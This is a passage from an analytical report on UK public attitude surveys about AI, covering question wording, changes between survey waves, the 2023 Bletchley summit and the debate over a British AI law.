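|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Attitudes differ most by political outlook where the state uses AI to police people or decide on their welfare benefits, and hardly at all for cancer detection. The left and right differ mainly in how concerned they are. For mental health chatbots, 36% of the left and 35% of the right saw a benefit, but 68% of the left were concerned, compared with 59% of the right. On police facial recognition, 63% of the left and 45% of the right worried about false accusations. Political outlook is still a weak guide to an individual's opinion. Together with ethnicity, income, age, education and digital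 skills, it accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores for police facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots.

Differences over laws were smaller. The "laws and regulations" item appealed to 76% of the left and 70% of the right, and to 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. The British Social Attitudes scale used to identify libertarians asks about things like sentencing, censorship and respect for authority, not markets, so a person who scores as libertarian could easily favour strict rules for companies. The second gap looks odd only if libertarians are people who want a small state, as the chapter describes them.

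People on higher incomes also had about 1.7 times the odds of ticking the item compared with people on lower incomes, and the ratio was about the same for people with basic digital skills compared with those without. This is another reason not to treat the item as a measure of support for regulation. People on low incomes see less net benefit in AI, yet were less likely to say that laws would make them comfortable with it. Some may doubt that laws would protect them.

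### What changed between the waves

For the six uses of AI that were in both surveys, ratings of benefit changed little. The share who thought cancer detection beneficial went from 88% to 86%, and the only clear change was for police facial recognition, from 86% to 91%. Concern rose, most sharply for welfare assessments, from 44% to 59%.

The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that concern rose for all six uses, whereas NatCen counted only five, leaving out driverless cars. Concern about driverless cars rose from 72% to 75%, and the sampling error on that comparison is about 2.4 points before weighting, so either count is defensible. According to the 2025 report, the number of repeated uses with more benefit than concern fell from five to three. The original five included welfare assessments, which scored +0.04 and which the first report had called balanced. Without welfare assessments, the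 number fell from four to three.

The rise from 62% to 72% for laws and regulations is too large to be sampling error. For two simple random samples, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{4010} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{3513}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

Weighting widens this. But even if it cut the effective size of both samples in half, the margin would be only 3 points.

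The addition of Northern Ireland cannot explain the rise either. It has just under 3% of UK adults, so the 2024 figure for Great Britain alone must be between about 71% and 74%, whatever people in Northern Ireland answered.

The change of panel and questionnaire is harder to dismiss. It seems to have moved some answers by about 10 points. In 2022, 35% of people said they had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, but in 2024 only 24% had. Awareness of robotic care assistants fell from 32% to 24%. People are unlikely to have become less aware of uses of AI in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so the samples or the questions must have differed in some way. However, awareness of driverless cars and welfare assessments hardly changed.

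Respondents in 2024 also selected more options on other questions. On loans, the share who chose "faster and easier" as a benefit rose from 52% to 58%, and the share who thought AI would discriminate less than bank staff rose from 39% to 44%. Worries about overreliance and individual circumstances rose by similar amounts. If people in 2024 were more willing to select options in general, that would have raised the figure for laws too. It probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the share choosing laws rose by 10 points and the share choosing appeals procedures by 6. The list that included laws also grew from seven items to eight, although the wording on laws stayed the same.

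The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute call comparisons between their waves "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time", which seems right. The share of people who wanted the reassurance of laws probably grew, but perhaps by much less than 10 points. It is much more certain that a majority wanted this in both waves.

The 2022 and 2024 results on who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely" are best not compared. In 2022, 41% chose an independent regulator, and in 2024, 58% did. But the first wave let people choose up to two options, while the second seems to have had no limit. The 2025 report doesn't mention one, and the regulator and the companies that develop AI each got 58%, international standards bodies about 36% and an oversight committee with citizen members about 31%, or roughly 183% in all. A limit of two would leave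 only about 17 points for the three remaining options, each of which had attracted at least 16% in 2022. Without the limit, nearly every option would gain support even if nobody had changed their mind.

The summary of the 2025 report also says that 58% think "both" the regulator and the companies should be responsible. But 58% chose the regulator and 58% chose the companies, so the share who chose both could be anywhere from 16% to 58%. Age divides people on who should be responsible more than politics divides them on laws. In 2022, 43% of 18–24-year-olds chose the companies, compared with 17% of people over 55. In 2024, people under 45 still preferred companies to a regulator, while those over 55 preferred a regulator.

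## Use of the surveys at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and in the debate over an AI law

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments, leading AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discussed the dangers of "frontier AI". In a paper for the summit, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) used that term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The table shows how the two surveys fit into the events of that year.

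| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June | The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute publish their first wave |
| 11 August–7 September | Savanta interviews people for the tracker's third wave |
| 25 September | The government publishes its introduction to the summit |
| 25 October | The government publishes a discussion paper on frontier AI |
| 26 October | The Ada Lovelace Institute publishes an evidence review for the summit |
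| 1–2 November | The summit meets |
| 6 December | CDEI publishes the tracker's third wave |

In the third wave, 34% of respondents put humans losing control of AI among the three greatest risks. The results came out nearly five weeks after the summit, though officials may have seen early results, since the interviews ended in early September. But when CDEI announced the findings, it referred to "international forums" for dealing with AI risks and didn't mention the summit.

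### The evidence review

The Ada Lovelace Institute's review, *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), was for policymakers at the summit and afterwards. It drew together 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative studies, six studies based on interviews or focus groups, and one peer research project. Its sources included the first Ada–Turing survey and the tracker's second wave, from which it took the finding that 43% of people trusted big technology companies to handle data safely and accountably.

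In a deliberative study, organisers recruit a varied group, give them evidence and access to experts, and let them discuss the subject before they reach conclusions. One example was the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which Ada convened to consider technologies such as facial recognition. Its members wanted an independent body to oversee biometrics, with penalties that matched the seriousness of a breach. Deliberation avoids a weakness of the Ada–Turing survey, in which many people rated technologies they had only just read about. But the groups are small, and the organisers choose the evidence and the experts.

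Field Reid and colleagues concluded that people welcome some uses of AI, especially in health and science, but worry about AI making decisions on matters like jobs and welfare. They found that people consistently wanted independent regulation with "teeth" and ways to appeal against AI decisions. They asked policymakers to strengthen regulation and to involve the public through bodies such as citizens' juries, whose conclusions should have a real effect on policy. They also suggested that a 2021 global citizens' assembly on climate could be a precedent for a permanent citizens' body on AI.

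The review had little evidence on frontier AI, the summit's subject. Frontier AI in 2023 consisted mainly of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the review's findings on these came from a single qualitative study by CDEI. Participants thought the models could be useful for summarising data, but worried about lost jobs, bias and the lack of human feeling in difficult conversations. Field Reid and colleagues acknowledged that evidence on foundation models was limited and called for more.

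Much of the evidence on regulation also came from Ada's own projects, and all three authors had worked on the first Ada–Turing report. Some of the agreement between studies may therefore reflect one organisation's choice of questions and methods. Not all of it can, because participants in a public dialogue that Ipsos MORI ran with other partners for the NHS AI Lab also wanted independent oversight of decisions about health data.

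### How far officials used the surveys

Neither survey seems to have had much influence on the summit. GO-Science based its paper on desk research and advice from more than 50 experts. This is a reasonable way to study what models can do, but it doesn't require asking the public. In December 2023 CDEI said the tracker would "continue to underpin" the government's approach to AI, but it gave no example of a decision the tracker had changed.

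In February 2024 the government responded to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, which had set out proposed policy. According to Financial Institutions News' *Government publishes response to AI Regulation White Paper* (2024), it accepted that legislation would eventually be necessary but wanted to settle a number of questions first. It also presented safety as a way to win public trust and encourage adoption. CDEI had made much the same argument when it launched the tracker. Ministers and the survey's sponsors therefore shared an assumption about trust, but this does not show that the survey persuaded anyone.

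Examples of the surveys' use are easier to find outside government, including by organisations with different aims. Ipsos cited both the government's survey work and the Ada–Turing survey in its report with the Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used the second wave of their survey to press for legislation. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reported that they welcomed a promise in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan to protect people from the most significant risks, but complained that the plan made no specific commitments on how to do it.

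### The case for and against a narrow agenda

The two series mostly asked about AI that people might meet as patients, benefit claimants, employees or passengers. The summit's first roundtable was about how people might misuse frontier AI to threaten global safety. Several critics thought this left out what mattered most to the public. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, warned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, not to lose sight of "here and now" threats to jobs. Field Reid and colleagues argued that AI safety should be understood as broadly as safety in medicine, food and air travel.

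Polling from the week of the summit supports the critics' account of what people were thinking about. According to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society.

The government defended the summit's narrow agenda on the grounds that it allowed a better discussion. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) described the summit as a space for "focused and deep discussion" that would complement existing international work on AI. The government also held discussions with outside groups beforehand and published a summary. At the summit, countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier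 risks and, more broadly, to work for AI that is, in the words of the UK government, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible".

The polls don't show that the summit chose the wrong subject, because how often people think about a danger is a poor guide to how serious it is. Few people thought much about pandemics in most years before 2020. The public also wanted the government to prepare for extreme risks from AI. Earlier in 2023, YouGov found that 64% thought the government should develop contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year before, even though AI ranked far behind nuclear war as a threat to human survival. Most people would probably have supported a meeting on frontier risks and also wanted action on jobs. The government's case is therefore strongest if it was dealing with everyday harms elsewhere, but critics could reasonably reply that it had no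 plans for an AI law at the time.

### Opinion on questions the two series did not ask

The tracker's question on loss of control is the closest either series came to asking about human extinction. Other organisations have asked about it directly, and their results depend heavily on the wording. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) describes a survey that asked people to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. In December 2025, by contrast, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

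These results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about a possibility they think is remote, and can agree that AI is dangerous without thinking of it unprompted. The 9% is closer to the share of people who consider AI a leading extinction risk, while the 75% shows that few people dismiss the idea when they hear it. Some of the difference may also be due to changes in opinion over time.

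Many people would go further than the policies in the Ada–Turing questionnaire. In a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in early 2025, 60% favoured a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. A tax on AI was less popular, with 47% in favour and 20% opposed, according to YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*. Voters were also more divided by party on the tax than they are on general questions about laws. At least 55% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters supported it, compared with 38% of Conservative voters and 34% of Reform UK voters.

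The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has better evidence on recent trends, because it draws its sample at random from people who completed its earlier surveys. In June 2026, 38% of the 3,510 adults it surveyed in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024 (ONS, 2026). Another 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal.

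Part of that 13-point rise could come from a change in the definition of AI that respondents read. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) added self-driving vehicles to its list of examples after August 2024, and driverless cars are among the least popular uses in the Ada–Turing survey. But pessimism also rose on another ONS question while the definition stayed the same. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally went from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in June 2026. The share who agreed has hardly changed since 2023, so the growth in pessimism has come mainly from people who used to be neutral.

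Only 4% of respondents said they would trust AI with decision-making in government, and 32% wouldn't trust it with any of the tasks listed. As in the Ada–Turing survey, answers depended on how AI would be used. People aged 70 or over were less likely than those under 30 to expect to benefit from AI (16% compared with 47%), but more likely to trust it with medical diagnosis and treatment (29% compared with 13%).

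Other polls in 2026 found similar attitudes. In April, King's College London's *AI and the future of work* (2026) reported that 41% of 2,000 respondents were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. That autumn, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of public warnings about the technology. In October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people in Britain were not fans of the big AI companies.

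### A promised law and its delay

Before the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. This promise was narrower than a law on all AI, and closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit than to the uses of AI covered in the Ada–Turing survey. Parker (2025), an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out in *Great (public) expectations* that Labour had still not proposed a bill eighteen months after winning the election.

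Ministers gave several reasons for waiting. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that the government would look for specific areas that needed regulation. The government was also promoting sandboxes, controlled trials in which businesses can test new products while exempt from some rules. Parker replied to Starmer that a lack of regulation makes testing harder, because organisations that buy AI systems can't examine the models inside them.

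Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, put more emphasis on the dangers of advanced AI but also declined to start with a British law. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham thought international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

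A reasonable argument for that order is that the companies that make the most powerful models are mostly foreign, so a British law might have a limited effect on how they develop them. But an international agreement could take years, and Britain doesn't need one to regulate how its own employers, police forces and hospitals use AI, which are the uses that the Ada–Turing survey covers best.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll of September 2025

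In September 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned a separate poll, solely about regulation, to find out more about what people wanted from it. The poll had a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on a result of 89% would be about 1.4 percentage points.

Three different results in the poll were 89%, which makes the figure easy to misquote. According to Parker:

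- 89% said it was important for AI to have independent regulation, and 1% said it was "not at all" important.
- 89% supported a power for the government or regulators to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm.
- 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down".

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported the result as 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. This seems to combine the answers on independence and on powers. This matters for policy because a person can want independent regulation without wanting a new regulator. Existing regulators could provide it, and Kendall's plan to regulate specific areas might satisfy many of the same respondents.

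The question about slowing things down is better than the "more comfortable" question in the Ada–Turing survey because it mentions a drawback, though only vaguely. Respondents might have been less willing to accept, for example, a two-year delay to a tool that detects cancer. They may also have disagreed about what counts as proof of safety. Almost three-quarters agreed that ethical or social objections can justify limiting or banning some uses of AI, even at an economic cost, which suggests that many people still support rules when they consider the drawbacks.

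Parker presents some other results less convincingly. To show that people care about national independence in AI, Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed with putting British AI companies first, even at the expense of more powerful foreign products, but some of the rest may have had no opinion. Parker also reports that "only 38%" thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules, without giving the share who disagreed.

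### Does Ada's advocacy bias the results?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for AI regulation and also helps to write the survey questions about it. A sceptic could suspect that it chose questions likely to produce the answers it wanted.

Its main surveys are partly protected against this because the Alan Turing Institute is a partner, outside organisations carry out the interviews, and anyone can check the published questionnaires and data. The two institutes also published results that are awkward for critics of AI, such as the finding that 91% of respondents thought police facial recognition beneficial.

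Even so, a research company can recruit an excellent sample and then ask a leading question, for example by reading out a one-sided list of options. Publishing the questions doesn't make them balanced, but it lets readers compare them with the claims people make from them, which are sometimes too strong. Parker wrote in 2025 that the public "have never wanted regulation more", citing the rise from 62% to 72% in the share who said laws would make them more comfortable. The institutes had warned in their own report that comparisons between the survey waves were not conclusive.

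Majority support for regulation is unlikely to be a product of bias in Ada's questions, because other organisations have also found support for it. In DSIT's Public Engagement Survey, 80% of respondents agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer, and DSIT had no obvious reason to exaggerate demand for a law that its ministers were delaying. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls from several countries by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also found general support for regulation, along with low to middling trust in technology companies.

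The level of support is less certain. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights in December 2025, and Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reported that 78% supported an independent regulator. That is 11 points below Ada's figure from three months earlier. The gap is too large to be sampling error and is more likely due to differences in wording or sample. Diffusion.Au isn't neutral either, since it presents its findings as a call for decision-makers to catch up with the public.
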